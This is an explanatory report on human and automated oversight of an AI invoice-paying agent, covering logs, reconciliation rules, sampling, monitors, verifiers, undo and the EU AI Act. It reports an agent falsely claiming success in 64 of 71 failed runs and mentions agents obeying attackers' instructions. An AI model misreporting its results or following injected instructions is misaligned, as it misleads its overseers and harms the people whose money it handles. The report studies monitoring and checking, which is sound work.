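A toy version with ordinary arithmetic shows the effect. Each event is a supplier number, and the starting code is 1. Each new code is the last three digits of the sum of the supplier number and seven times the previous code. Payments to suppliers 2108, 2217 and 2304 give the codes 115, 022 and 458. If someone later changes 2217 to 2216, to make it seem that the agent paid the right Oskell, the codes become 115, 021 and 451. Anyone who kept a copy of the original last code, 458, can see that the record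 has changed.

That copy must be kept where anyone who can edit the log can't reach it, because someone who controls the whole log can recalculate every code. Without the copy, they could also delete the last few events and leave a shorter chain that still looks valid. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes anchoring an agent's records on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to rewrite. A small company could email the latest code to its outside accountant after each run.

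A hash chain protects the entries in a log whether or not they are true, and it cannot show what was never recorded. The chain stays intact if the runtime didn't record the supplier search, or if the agent wrote "payee checked" without checking. It would not have helped anyone find the Oskell error, because nobody tampered with the log. It becomes useful in a dispute, for example if the company blames the agent's supplier for a large loss and that supplier keeps the only log. Wang and colleagues found that descriptions of existing systems for recording agents' work do not report this kind of protection. They conclude that people can trust a trace only as much as they trust whoever holds it.

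### Volume, privacy and missing logs

Text takes up little storage. If the agent produces 12 events per invoice and each takes up two kilobytes, the run of 40 invoices needs about one megabyte. Screenshots need much more. At one every three seconds, with 90 seconds per invoice, the run produces 1,200 of them, or about 600 megabytes if each takes up half a megabyte. A company can store that much, but nobody will look through 1,200 pictures, so the searchable events have to show which screenshots are worth opening. Too many events can also be a problem. According to Greptime (2026), which sells a database for such records, OpenTelemetry stopped creating a separate event for each message because long conversations produced too many events and searching them was difficult.

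The log's contents are a bigger worry than its volume. A mailbox search may copy unrelated private emails into the log, and a screenshot of the bank's portal may show the company's balance. If an agent types a password, the log may record it. An audit trail that covers four systems can therefore become the most sensitive file in the company, and anyone who breaks into it gets information from all four.

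OpenTelemetry leaves inputs and results out by default for this reason, and also cites storage costs and regulation. For live systems, it suggests storing the contents separately, with their own access rules, and keeping only a reference in the log. The bookkeeper could then run the query on names and invoice numbers without being able to open everyone's email. If the log also contains a hash of each stored document, the company can delete the document later without breaking the chain. Short or predictable contents need a random value added before hashing, or someone could guess them and check the guess against the hash.

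A company that finds all this too much could keep full inputs and results for only a few kinds of action. In the invoice run, records of the supplier search and the payment would be enough to explain the Oskell error. But someone has to choose these actions before knowing what will go wrong.

Some systems offer no usable log. A website may show an order's current status but not its history, or delete the history after 90 days. The agent's software then has to collect evidence as the agent works, by saving the confirmation page or downloading a statement. A saved page shows what the system displayed, which may differ from what it did later, so a statement downloaded the next day is better evidence that a payment went through.

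### What two current products record

Microsoft's Copilot Studio lets companies build computer-use agents. In a preview feature, the agent can email a person when it needs confirmation or more information. According to Microsoft, the email contains a link to the run, a deadline, a box for the answer, and the names of the agent, the tool and the tool's maker. If nobody answers by the deadline, the run stops.

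People's answers to the agent's requests may remain in the organisation's audit logs, which helps a reviewer establish who approved an action. Because the answers may be kept, Microsoft warns people not to include passwords or card numbers in them. A model decides when to ask, and Microsoft cautions that it may not ask when a person would want it to. A log without requests is therefore poor evidence that the run contained no doubtful decisions.

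Honeycomb, a monitoring service for software developers, displays an agent's steps on a timeline. It requires every record to include a conversation identifier, which it uses to group the steps of one session even when they belong to several traces. This makes it easier to follow a run from start to finish, but the timeline can contain only what the developer chose to send, so it will lack search results if the developer left them out.

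Both products are mainly for people who build agents. In Copilot Studio, only the maker of a computer-use tool can open its detailed logs in the activity panel. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations using agents insist on access to the records they would need after an incident. Without it, a bookkeeper whose invoice tool came from a consultant would have to ask the consultant for the record of the search that returned two Oskells.

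## Making the check small enough to do well

A full record of the run would let the bookkeeper explain the Oskell payment, but only after somebody noticed it. To catch the next such error by hand, the bookkeeper has to open 40 invoices every month, which takes 80 minutes and steady attention, even though errors are rare. Software can instead make the comparisons that need no judgement, leaving the bookkeeper a task short enough to do properly.

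### Rules that hold across systems

Reconciliation gets much easier once the company writes down what must be true after every correct run. Five rules would cover most of the invoice run:

| Rule | Records to compare | Error it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The payee is the firm that sent the invoice | Mailbox and bank | The Oskell payment |
| Every invoice has exactly one payment | Mailbox and bank | An overlooked invoice, or a second payment after a restart |
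| The amount paid is the amount on the invoice | Mailbox and bank | A mistyped amount |
| Every invoice marked as paid has a payment | Accounting system and bank | A run that stopped partway |
| No payment is for an invoice on hold | List of holds and bank | A payment the purchasing manager wanted to delay |

Software can test these rules on all 40 invoices and show the bookkeeper only the exceptions. For the payee rule, the exceptions would be the seven invoices that the database query returned, which take 14 minutes to check.

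The six false matches will come back next month, so the company will want to store each confirmed pair of names and stop showing it. But a hurried bookkeeper may also confirm the Oskell pair, because it looks like the others, and the check would then miss every later mix-up between the two firms. Storing the bank account number with each pair and rereading the list once or twice a year both help a little.

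Rules cover only what someone anticipated and some system recorded. The last rule in the table can't catch a hold that the purchasing manager agrees by phone and never enters in the list. The software also has to look in the right place. *OpenComputer* (2026), which describes a set of test tasks for computer-use agents, points out that many conditions for success lie in an application's stored state and don't show in a screenshot, so its checks read that state directly. For example, a screenshot of the bank's payment list might cut the payee's name to "Oskell Print S", which fits both firms.

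An empty list of exceptions can also mean that the check is broken. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, tested ways of checking programs written by an AI agent. After their runs, they found that their test software had called 282 tests incorrectly, so those tests failed on every program, including the correct ones. A bug that makes every payment pass would be harder to spot because it produces no failures. The company can guard against such a bug by adding a wrong payment to a copy of the data and confirming that the rule finds it.

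### How many payments to sample

Not every task has rules this tidy, and a bookkeeper may want to look at some payments anyway. Suppose that each payment has a chance p of being wrong, independently of the others, and that the bookkeeper recognises every wrong payment they open. The chance that n payments chosen at random are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one error, that must be no more than 5%:

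(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, which gives the earlier rule of thumb in another form:

n ≈ 3 ÷ p

| Error rate | Payments to check | Time at 40 a month | Chance that a run of 40 contains any error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 40 | 120 | 3 months | 64% |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 7.5 months | 33% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | Over 6 years | 4% |

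Forty invoices are too few to reliably reveal rare errors, even if the bookkeeper opens every one. If one invoice in 100 is wrong, about two-thirds of 40-invoice runs contain no errors. If the check catches only a share d of the wrong payments it covers, and p is the error rate, the sample must grow to about 3 ÷ (p × d) payments for a 95% chance of catching at least one error.

A small sample is also poor protection against a single error. If one payment in a run of 40 is wrong and the bookkeeper opens ten at random, they have a 25% chance of opening the wrong one. To have a 95% chance, they would have to open 38. But a small sample can show that the agent has become much worse, perhaps because its developer has replaced the model. If one payment in five is now wrong, about 15 checks will probably reveal it.

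Large payments need a full check because errors in them can lose the company more money. Suppose five of the 40 invoices are above $1,000 and together make up $14,000 of the $20,000 total. Five invoices chosen at random would cover 12.5% of the money on average, while the five largest would cover 70%, including the $1,840 to Oskell Print Supplies. The bookkeeper can check the five largest every month, plus a few of the others at random. Choosing those at random is better than picking the ones that look odd, because the Oskell payment didn't look odd.

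The formula also assumes that errors are spread randomly across payments, but an agent's errors may not be. An agent that picks the closest match by name can confuse the two Oskells every month yet never make a mistake with a supplier whose name is distinctive. Checking the nine past payments where the search returned more than one supplier would then be far more useful than checking 120 at random.

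### An alarm on the agent's behaviour

Rules and samples both need someone who can say what a correct result looks like. A monitor can instead look for signs that a run is going badly, as the one in *CURA* does for a computer-use agent. That agent claimed success in 64 of its 71 failed runs and 267 of its 290 successful ones. Runs in which it claimed success failed 19.3% of the time, barely less than the 19.7% for all runs.

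The monitor gives each step a score, S(t), based on six signals. These include how much text the agent produces, whether it writes phrases such as "not working", and how far the next screen differs from what is usual in successful runs. It then keeps a running total:

W(t) = max(0, W(t − 1) + S(t) − 0.5)

The alarm sounds when the total reaches a threshold, which was about 17 in the main test. If every step scores 2, the total rises by 1.5 each time and the alarm sounds on the 12th step. One strange step among ordinary ones has no lasting effect, because the total gradually falls back towards zero. The researchers set the threshold using only successful runs, so a company could set its own without collecting known failures.

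The alarm caught 42.3% of the failures, typically 31 steps before the run ended, and sounded in 6.6% of the successful runs. It was best at detecting long struggles. It caught 61% of failures in tasks with several applications, 22% in browser tasks and none in document editing. Much of its ability to detect failures comes from the fact that failing runs go on longer. In a matched test, an alarm based only on the amount of text caught 34% of failures, while the full monitor caught 41% at a similar false-alarm rate.

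In one document task, the agent correctly carried out a plan that contained wrong assumptions about formatting, and the result scored 0.29 out of 1. With the right content, the same agent scored 0.99, and nothing in its behaviour distinguished the two runs. The Oskell payment is an error of this kind, so the alarm would probably not sound.

### When most alarms are false

Nearly one run in five failed in that test. A company that lets an agent pay its suppliers presumably expects better, and a lower failure rate makes each alarm less believable. If the failure rate is f, the share of alarms that are real is

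(f × 0.423) ÷ (f × 0.423 + (1 − f) × 0.066)

For 10,000 runs, this gives:

| | Failure rate in the test (19.7%) | Failure rate of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 1,967 | 200 |
| Real alarms | 832 | 85 |
| False alarms | 530 | 647 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 61% | 12% |
| Failures with no alarm | 1,135 | 115 |

The monitor is equally good in both columns, but at a 2% failure rate about seven in eight of its alarms are false. A stricter threshold helps only somewhat. It cut false alarms to 2.4% of successful runs but caught only 28.2% of failures, and at a 2% failure rate about 19% of its alarms would be real.

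People notice when alarms are unreliable. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) found in *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* that about 90% of participants responded to alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true. If 12% of alarms were true, a bookkeeper who did the same would look into 12% of them, and so catch about 5% of the failures.

Ignoring an alarm can be reasonable, though. The monitor flags a whole run without identifying what went wrong, and checking all 40 invoices costs $40. If a failed run contains one wrong payment that costs $300, and the check catches 90% of them, looking into an alarm saves an average of 0.116 × 0.9 × $300, or about $31, which is less than the check costs. If the alarm pointed to a single payment, a $1 check would be well worth it at the same odds.

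Another option is to send the alarms to a stronger model. The researchers tested this by rerunning 70 of the failed tasks with an AI supervisor that stepped in when the alarm sounded. It stepped in on 38 of them, and 23 of the 70 succeeded. But when they reran 46 successful tasks that had set off false alarms, only 38 succeeded again. Some of those eight failures may be due to chance, since an agent doesn't act identically each time. The false-alarm rate also tripled when they used the same threshold with a different planning model, so a company would have to reset the threshold after upgrading its model.

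### Programs that judge the work

An automatic verifier examines the finished run and decides whether the agent did what the user asked. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes one built mainly at Microsoft. It first writes criteria from the task alone, so that the agent's behaviour can't shape them. It then picks the most relevant screenshots for each criterion, scores the run against the criteria, and looks for side effects the user didn't request, such as an extra item in a shopping cart.

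On two sets of runs that people had also judged, the verifier accepted 1% and 8% of the failures. Two older verifiers, with their original models, accepted between 22% and 60%. But the newer verifier also rejected about a third of the runs that people considered successful. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 runs fail and that the verifier performs as it did on the less favourable set. It would reject 322 runs, including about 18 of the failures, and accept about two failures. The behaviour alarm would flag only 73 runs but miss 12 failures. Which is better depends on whether the company can review a third of its runs.

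These rates come from a small web agent that failed often, and a better agent's remaining failures may be harder to recognise. The comparison also treats human judgement as the truth, which favours the human reviewers. On one set of runs, reviewers judged each run before seeing the verifier's verdict and reasons. They then changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. Rosset and colleagues attribute this to failures the reviewers had missed. Some reviewers may also have deferred to the verifier, and nobody can tell how many without an independent answer key.

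Other checkers run before each action. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes one that can stop an action, as an approval classifier can, but also receives the current screen. It quickly passes actions that clearly fit the task and analyses the rest, predicting what each would do. If it flags an action, it sends the agent the reason and lets it try again. In live tests, it flagged 16% of steps, and the agent eventually corrected 78% of those. Checking took about seven of the 28 seconds per step.

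On recorded runs, 89.9% of the checker's objections were right, compared with about half for earlier methods, and it caught 76.8% of the bad actions. But 44% of the steps in that test were bad, many because the researchers had chosen runs in which an attack succeeded. The results imply that the checker objected to about 7% of the good steps. If its error rates stayed the same but only one step in 50 were bad, about 19% of its objections would be right. Mistakes in the agent's own reasoning were also harder to detect than obedience to an attacker's instructions.

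To save time, this checker keeps a short summary of each earlier step instead of the screenshot. A summary such as "opened an invoice from Oskell Print" would omit the one word needed for the check.

### Checkers with the same blind spots

Adding a second checker helps only with errors that the first one misses. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the share of false claims that two checkers both accept as

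F = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares each accepts alone, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose that one checker accepts 10% of wrong payments and another accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, only 0.5% get past both. If every payment that fools the better checker also fools the other one, 5% do, and the weaker checker has added nothing.

Real models fall between these extremes. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models judge true and false statements, and the average correlation between two models' text answers was 0.25. At that correlation, 2.1% of the wrong payments would get past both checkers, about four times as many as if the checkers' errors were independent.

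Buying the second model from another company is a weak remedy for shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more between models from the same developer, but also between more accurate models, which are the ones a company would want to use. When Gorbett and colleagues read models' judgements from their internal activity, pairs from the same family jointly accepted 9.8% of false statements, and mixed pairs accepted 8.9%. With a different way of reading that activity, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. Using a different kind of program may not help either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the errors of language models overlapped with those of models built specifically to make decisions.

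Different information seems to matter more. Sion and April planted 46 faults in three small web services. Tests written by the agent that had built its own version of each service caught 85.1%. The same model, starting afresh from the specification and reading the code only later, caught 95.4%. A model from another provider, given the same fresh start, caught 85.1%, though it may just have been less capable. The builder had usually handled the subtle cases correctly but hadn't thought to test them.

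For the invoices, the second checker should therefore receive the invoice and the bank record, but not the agent's choice of supplier or its reasons. If the checker starts from "supplier 2217, with an open order for at least $1,840", it may well approve the payment for the same reason the agent made it.

A stricter checker also blocks correct work. Even after Sion and April allowed for the fault in their test software, the combined checks of the fresh-start model would have blocked a correct program in eight of 15 cases. Most of these blocks came from tests for something the specification didn't require.

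A company seldom knows the correct answers for its own payments, but it can still test a checker for contradictions. It can ask the checker, separately, whether the payee is the firm that sent the invoice and whether the payee is a different firm. If the checker says yes to both, one answer must be wrong. The test can't catch a checker that gets both questions wrong, because its answers are consistent with each other.

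### Giving work back and planting errors

If software handles nearly everything, the bookkeeper loses the practice needed for the remaining work. Adaptive automation addresses this by shifting tasks between the person and the software over time. According to *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis*, engineers introduced it because people who only monitor soon perform worse, so it gives them small manual tasks from time to time.

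Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested the idea in a flight simulation much like the one in the early complacency experiments. Automation watched the engines during three half-hour sessions. One group took the engine task back for ten minutes in the middle of the second session, while people in another group did so only if they had been monitoring poorly. Both arrangements improved monitoring. The experiment lasted 90 minutes, so it can't show how often an office worker would need to take a task back.

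The bookkeeper could pay four randomly chosen invoices by hand each month. At five minutes each, that takes 20 minutes, and a person entering payments can make mistakes too. If Oskell Print Services sends one invoice a month, the bookkeeper has a 72% chance of paying at least one of them by hand within a year and seeing both Oskells in the search results.

A company has to measure how well people check before it can return work only to those whose checking has slipped. Airports do this with threat image projection, which inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and shows screeners whether they caught the weapons. Anthropic's test with 1,053 people applied the same principle by replacing a harmless command with a dangerous one.

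Planted errors may also improve performance by making errors less rare. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) tried several ways to stop people from missing rare targets, and most failed. Short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback did help when people went back to rare targets. The practice mainly made people more willing to say a target was present, so a company should expect more false alarms too.

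Suppose that over several months someone plants 20 wrong payments in the bookkeeper's review list and the bookkeeper catches 14, an estimated detection rate of 70%. If the bookkeeper also found seven real errors in that time, there were probably about ten, and three got through. With only 20 planted errors, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. The estimate will also tend to be too high if the planted errors are easier to see than real ones.

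The planted payments must stay in the review list and never reach the bank. People also resent tests that feel like traps, and they may learn to recognise the fakes.

### Deciding before seeing the agent's answer

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested ways to make people think before they accept an AI's advice. They asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to ask for it, and some had to wait for it. These participants relied less on wrong suggestions than people who got a suggestion and an explanation straight away. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and people who enjoy demanding thinking benefited more.

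For a payment, the screen could show the invoice and the supplier list and ask the bookkeeper to choose a supplier before revealing the agent's choice. Both Oskells would be in the list, and the payment would stop if the two choices differed. Doing this for all 40 invoices would mean matching them again by hand, which is most of the work the company wanted to save. This check makes more sense for the few payments where the agent found two possible suppliers or the amount is large.

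### Staging, compensation and undo

All these checks are more useful before the money leaves. In staged execution, the agent prepares the whole run but holds back the steps that are hard to reverse. It could enter the 40 payments as drafts, since many business accounts let one user enter payments and another release them. Software would then compare the drafts with the invoices, and the bookkeeper would release 33 payments and look into the seven exceptions. The suppliers may get their money a day later. If bank details can change in the meantime, the comparison has to run just before release. Staging fails if the bookkeeper releases all 40 without opening the exceptions, because it then becomes one large approval prompt.

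Once a step has taken effect, the company may need a compensating action. *POLAR* (2026) describes SagaLLM, a system that prepares such actions when it plans the work and runs them in reverse order if a step fails. Software can't guarantee that this will work for the Oskell payment, because another firm has to return the money.

What happens when software knows of no compensating action is just as important. The tool described in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) then assumes that the original action had no side effects. If nobody had registered a way to reverse a bank payment, the recovery would skip it. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, make the safer assumption that an unrecognised action is irreversible. They sort actions into five classes, here with examples from the invoice run:

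| Class | What recovery takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | Searching for a supplier |
| Restorable | Putting back a saved state that no outsider has seen change | Editing a private draft |
| Compensable | A further action at a known, limited cost | A wrong ledger entry |
| Hard to recover | Another person's help or open-ended effort | A payment to the wrong firm |
| Irreversible | Nothing can recall or make up for it | Sending one supplier's prices to a competitor |

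Their draft list of 536 tools for agents includes 203 that change something, and they labelled 115 of those irreversible. The labels are uncertain. When one of the two authors reviewed 148 tools with AI help, that author agreed with the list on 75 and rated 67 as harder to reverse than the list did.

An undo can also destroy good work. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file and someone else then changed it. Restoring the saved copy erased both changes every time. A tool that merged the versions removed only the agent's edit when the two changes were in separate paragraphs, and left the file alone when they were on the same line. Similarly, restoring last night's copy of the accounts would remove the Oskell entry along with everything a clerk had entered that morning. A counter-entry would avoid losing the clerk's work. Waghmare and Sufi conclude that an "undo" command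 is not enough to justify letting an agent act alone. Someone also has to save the earlier state, have the authority to restore it, test the procedure and protect later work.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes what an agent has in its memory from what it has changed in the world. Software can always roll back the memory, but only some of the changes. Resetting the agent to an earlier point after 23 payments could therefore be harmful, because its memory would no longer include payments the bank had already made. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of memory and state in agents, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works, and ways to undo outside effects such as payments were even rarer. Yang and colleagues make these limits visible with an undo window that shows which steps the software would restore and marks those it can't.

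People also disagree about what a good recovery is. Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, asked people to compare plans for repairing damage done by an agent. Agreement between two people rating the same pair of plans was 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Overall, people preferred quick plans aimed at the immediate problem to thorough ones. A bookkeeper with that preference would recover the $1,840 and might never get round to the nine earlier payments where the agent had more than one supplier to choose from.

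In one test case, an agent has posted a file of sensitive employee information in a public chat channel instead of a private one. It deletes the message, checks who still has access, posts the file in the right channel and tells the people concerned. Deleting the message keeps anyone else from opening the file through it, but anyone who had already read the file still knows what was in it.

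## Who is responsible for the checking

When nobody can fully undo a mistake, people usually ask who should have caught it. Suppose that Oskell Print Supplies has gone out of business and the $1,840 is lost. The bookkeeper is the obvious person to blame, having asked for the run and received the summary. But the company gave the agent access to the bank, and the builder let it choose between two suppliers without asking. Any of the three could have prevented the error:

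| Who | What they could have done | Why they might not have |
|---|---|---|
| The bookkeeper, who uses the agent | Compare the invoice with the bank record | A payroll was due, and the summary gave no sign of trouble |
| The company, which deploys the agent | Hold payments as drafts until someone had compared the names | Nobody had thought of this error, and suppliers like prompt payment |
| The builder | Make the agent stop when two suppliers match | Customers dislike interruptions |

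The company and the builder each needed to make one good decision, which would have applied to every run. The bookkeeper had to find one wrong payment among 40 and be ready to do it again every month.

### The moral crumple zone

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a system they had little control over fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the nearest human operator protects the technology by absorbing the blame.

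One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only whether the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators misread the state of the plant, and many accounts blamed them. The word "paid" in the accounting system can mislead a bookkeeper in much the same way.

Passi and Singh warn that users of AI agents could end up in this position. They cite OpenAI's 2025 announcement of ChatGPT's agent mode, in which the company told users "you're always in control" because the agent asks permission for consequential actions and users can interrupt it. Anthropic's paid testers refused few dangerous commands, so the chance to say no is weak evidence that a user was in control.

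Elish's concern is with people who get more blame than their control over the system justifies, so it matters what the bookkeeper could see and how much time they had. A bookkeeper who had two free hours, knew about the two Oskells and didn't open the invoice still deserves much of the blame.

### Can requiring a human make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the policy researcher Ben Green examined 41 such policies. Green argued that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies require, and that the promise of a human check makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed algorithm and to blame frontline staff when it fails. Green proposed that agencies should first have to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that the planned oversight works, and that the public should be able to review their case.

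The same thing can happen in a company. A manager who would never let an agent pay suppliers without supervision might agree to let it pay them because "the bookkeeper reviews every payment". If the bookkeeper catches only 30% of errors, the manager, by relying on that review, has accepted a risk they would otherwise have refused.

The strongest reply is that a named person with authority to stop the system is valuable even if they are poor at spotting errors. They provide contestability, the ability of someone affected by a decision to challenge it and get it changed. They also have a duty to look, whereas if nobody is named, everyone may assume that someone else is checking. When Oskell Print Services calls about its money, the named person has to answer. They then know which invoice to open and have a reason to doubt the record, so the research on rare errors and fading attention matters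 much less.

This reply works better for complaints than for monitoring. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, describes a talk by the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg at a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. She listed examining a result after someone contests it separately from monitoring a system and intervening. People can contest a decision only if they know about it. A printing firm will notice that it hasn't been paid, but a job applicant may never learn that an agent filtered them out.

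There is a good case for keeping the named person, but Green is right that naming someone doesn't show that anyone will catch unreported errors. A company can address both points by naming someone and, before relying on them, measuring what share of planted errors they catch.

### What kind of accountability improves checking?

People might check more carefully if they expect to answer for the result. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in 2000 with a simulated flight task and an imperfect automated aid. Participants made fewer errors of omission and commission when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

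In *When humans stop thinking*, Le and Kunz report six experiments with 1,370 participants, who imagined doing a service job and reviewed AI output that contained factual errors. In the first experiment, participants checked four social media posts for a clothing shop. Two were wrong, including one that said the shop was open around the clock. Some participants read that they had to verify everything thoroughly, justify their decisions and submit the posts to a manager. Others read that a basic check was enough and no manager would look at the posts.

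Participants who felt more accountable were less complacent, and less complacent participants were less likely to accept the wrong posts. A second experiment, with 160 retail employees, gave similar results. Employees with more years in retail were no less complacent.

The link between low accountability and complacency was strongest when the task was complex and people also had other urgent work. In an experiment on scheduling for a clinic, complacent people were less willing to check the AI's work if their job depended on a team, but not if they worked independently. Le and Kunz had predicted this because people in a team may expect someone else to catch mistakes. Both conditions apply to a bookkeeper who still has payroll to finish and works with colleagues in purchasing.

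The last experiment compared two kinds of accountability. Participants handled a warranty claim and learned that they would be judged either on following the company's procedure or on the results of their decision. More complacent people were more inclined to trust a wrong AI-written letter when procedure counted, but Le and Kunz found no significant link when results counted. The two groups hardly differed among people of average complacency, so answering for results seems to have helped mainly the most complacent.

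Together, the experiments favour holding people accountable for accuracy and results rather than for following a procedure, but the newer evidence is weaker than it looks. The main analyses used how accountable people felt, not which instructions they had received, and conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more carefully. In the first experiment, the stricter instructions raised that feeling only from 5.6 to 6.1 on a seven-point scale. Le and Kunz also found no significant direct effect of accountability on whether people accepted wrong output, only an indirect effect through measured complacency.

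If the bookkeeper is accountable for procedure, they might sign a form each month that says "40 payments reviewed". If they are accountable for results, they would answer for wrong payments that the records could have revealed. Real errors are too rare and surface too late to be a fair basis for judging anyone, and a bookkeeper could be blamed for one they had no time to look for. Planted errors are fairer because the company knows each one could be found and can give feedback the same week.

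### The conditions for effective oversight

Passi and Singh set out four conditions for effective oversight, and Langer and colleagues arrived at a similar list. Their "epistemic access" means being able to know what matters in a situation, and "causal power" means being able to change what happens.

| Passi and Singh | What the bookkeeper needs | Langer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | To know that the agent matches suppliers by name | Epistemic access |
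| Observation | To see that a search returned two suppliers | Epistemic access |
| Control | To set limits on what the agent may pay | Causal power |
| Intervention | To hold back a payment before the money leaves | Causal power |
| – | To keep checking properly when tired or rushed | Self-control |
| – | To want to find errors, and not only to finish | Fitting intentions |

The last two rows are a useful addition because someone can have the information and authority they need and still not want to find a problem. For example, a bookkeeper whose bonus depends on paying suppliers quickly has a reason not to check the payments carefully.

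In another talk at the seminar, Langer and Sarah Sterz argued that an overseer is effective exactly when they are morally responsible and have fitting intentions. On this view, a bookkeeper who couldn't see the supplier search can't be fully responsible for the wrong choice. That supports Elish's complaint, since a company that blames the bookkeeper is blaming someone who could not have done the checking.

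Langer and colleagues define oversight as monitoring and intervening, typically while the system runs, and treat training and design as ways to make it possible. Passi and Singh also count steering beforehand and auditing afterwards as oversight. Their definition suits the invoice run better.

Passi and Singh conclude that builders and deployers have to create these conditions, since users can't do it alone. They recommend that builders let people click on part of a result to see the steps behind it. Clicking on "Oskell Print Supplies" could then open the search that returned both firms. Builders should also explain what each setting does, show experts detailed records, and give novices alerts and simpler summaries.

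Before adopting a product, organisations that deploy agents should secure the right to an independent assessment as well as access to logs. They should decide in advance what counts as an incident, and include cases where the agent got an acceptable result by an unacceptable method, as it did with the fruit-fly data. They should also decide who can stop a run, cancel the agent's logins or demand that it repeat the work, and give those people time and training. Teams and the wider organisation need their own reviews too. Passi and Singh did not test whether these measures help people catch more errors, but a bookkeeper who has no time to check payments and no power to stop them is unlikely to prevent many mistakes.

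### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. It calls a system's builder the "provider" and the organisation that uses it the "deployer". Four of its articles deal with overseeing high-risk systems and keeping records of what they do:

| Article | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system to log events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor its operation |
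| 14 | Mainly the provider | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely, while staying aware of automation bias |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls, generally for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor the system, and keep the logs it controls, generally for at least six months |

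These duties match much of what Passi and Singh recommend, including the link between responsibility and authority. Some of the duties may achieve less than they seem to. Making people aware of automation bias is unlikely to be enough, since training doesn't seem to prevent it. For most systems, Article 12 doesn't list the specific events to record, so a provider might comply even if its log omits the equivalent of the supplier search. Stopping safely is also hard to define for office work. Participants at the Dagstuhl seminar raised this problem for systems that match people to jobs, and it also applies to an invoice run that stops after 23 payments.

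As of December 2026, none of the four articles applies. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for a list of high-risk uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. One reason was that the technical standards explaining how to comply were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one of these standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, has appeared. Systems on the market before the new dates will generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly.

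Even then, these articles will not normally cover an agent that only pays supplier invoices. The high-risk uses include analysing CVs, evaluating exams and assessing loan applications, according to Euronews (2025), but paying suppliers isn't one of them. The European Union also clarified in 2026 that software used only for automation or convenience doesn't count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. People who use an agent privately, for example to shop, have no duty under the Act to oversee it.

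The same agent can become high-risk if its work changes. If the company starts using its invoice agent to rank job applicants, the company may take on the provider's duties. The original builder then normally has to share technical documentation and known weaknesses, and provide access for testing, unless it clearly specified beforehand that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. One sentence in the builder's terms could therefore leave the company to meet the provider's duties without the builder's help.

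Article 4 already requires every provider and deployer, including those of ordinary office agents, to take measures to support its staff's AI literacy, meaning the knowledge they need to use AI sensibly. The 2026 amendment weakened an earlier duty to ensure a sufficient level of literacy, and companies no longer have to guarantee that any individual reaches that level. Showing the bookkeeper how the agent confuses similar names would be a reasonable measure, but Article 4 doesn't require the company to give the bookkeeper time to check.

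### How many hours checking takes

The earlier figures are enough for a rough staffing estimate. Each comparison of an invoice with the bank record takes two minutes and catches 90% of wrong payees. For sampling, suppose the bookkeeper opens the five largest invoices and five chosen at random from the other 35. For exception-only checking, they open only the seven that software flags because the names differ.

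| Method | Invoices opened | Time per month | Time per year | Chance of catching the Oskell error | Chance for a small payment to the wrong firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 40 | 80 minutes | 16 hours | 90% | 90% |
| Sampled | 10 | 20 minutes | 4 hours | 90% | 13% |
| Exception-only | 7 | 14 minutes | 2.8 hours | 90% | 90% |

The table leaves out the work of setting up exception-only checking, which otherwise looks clearly best for this kind of error. If writing and testing the comparison takes eight hours and maintaining it takes one hour a month, exception-only checking takes 22.8 hours in the first year and 14.8 hours in each later year, compared with 16 hours a year for checking everything by hand. With these figures, exception-only checking saves time in its first year only if the company pays more than about 60 invoices a month.

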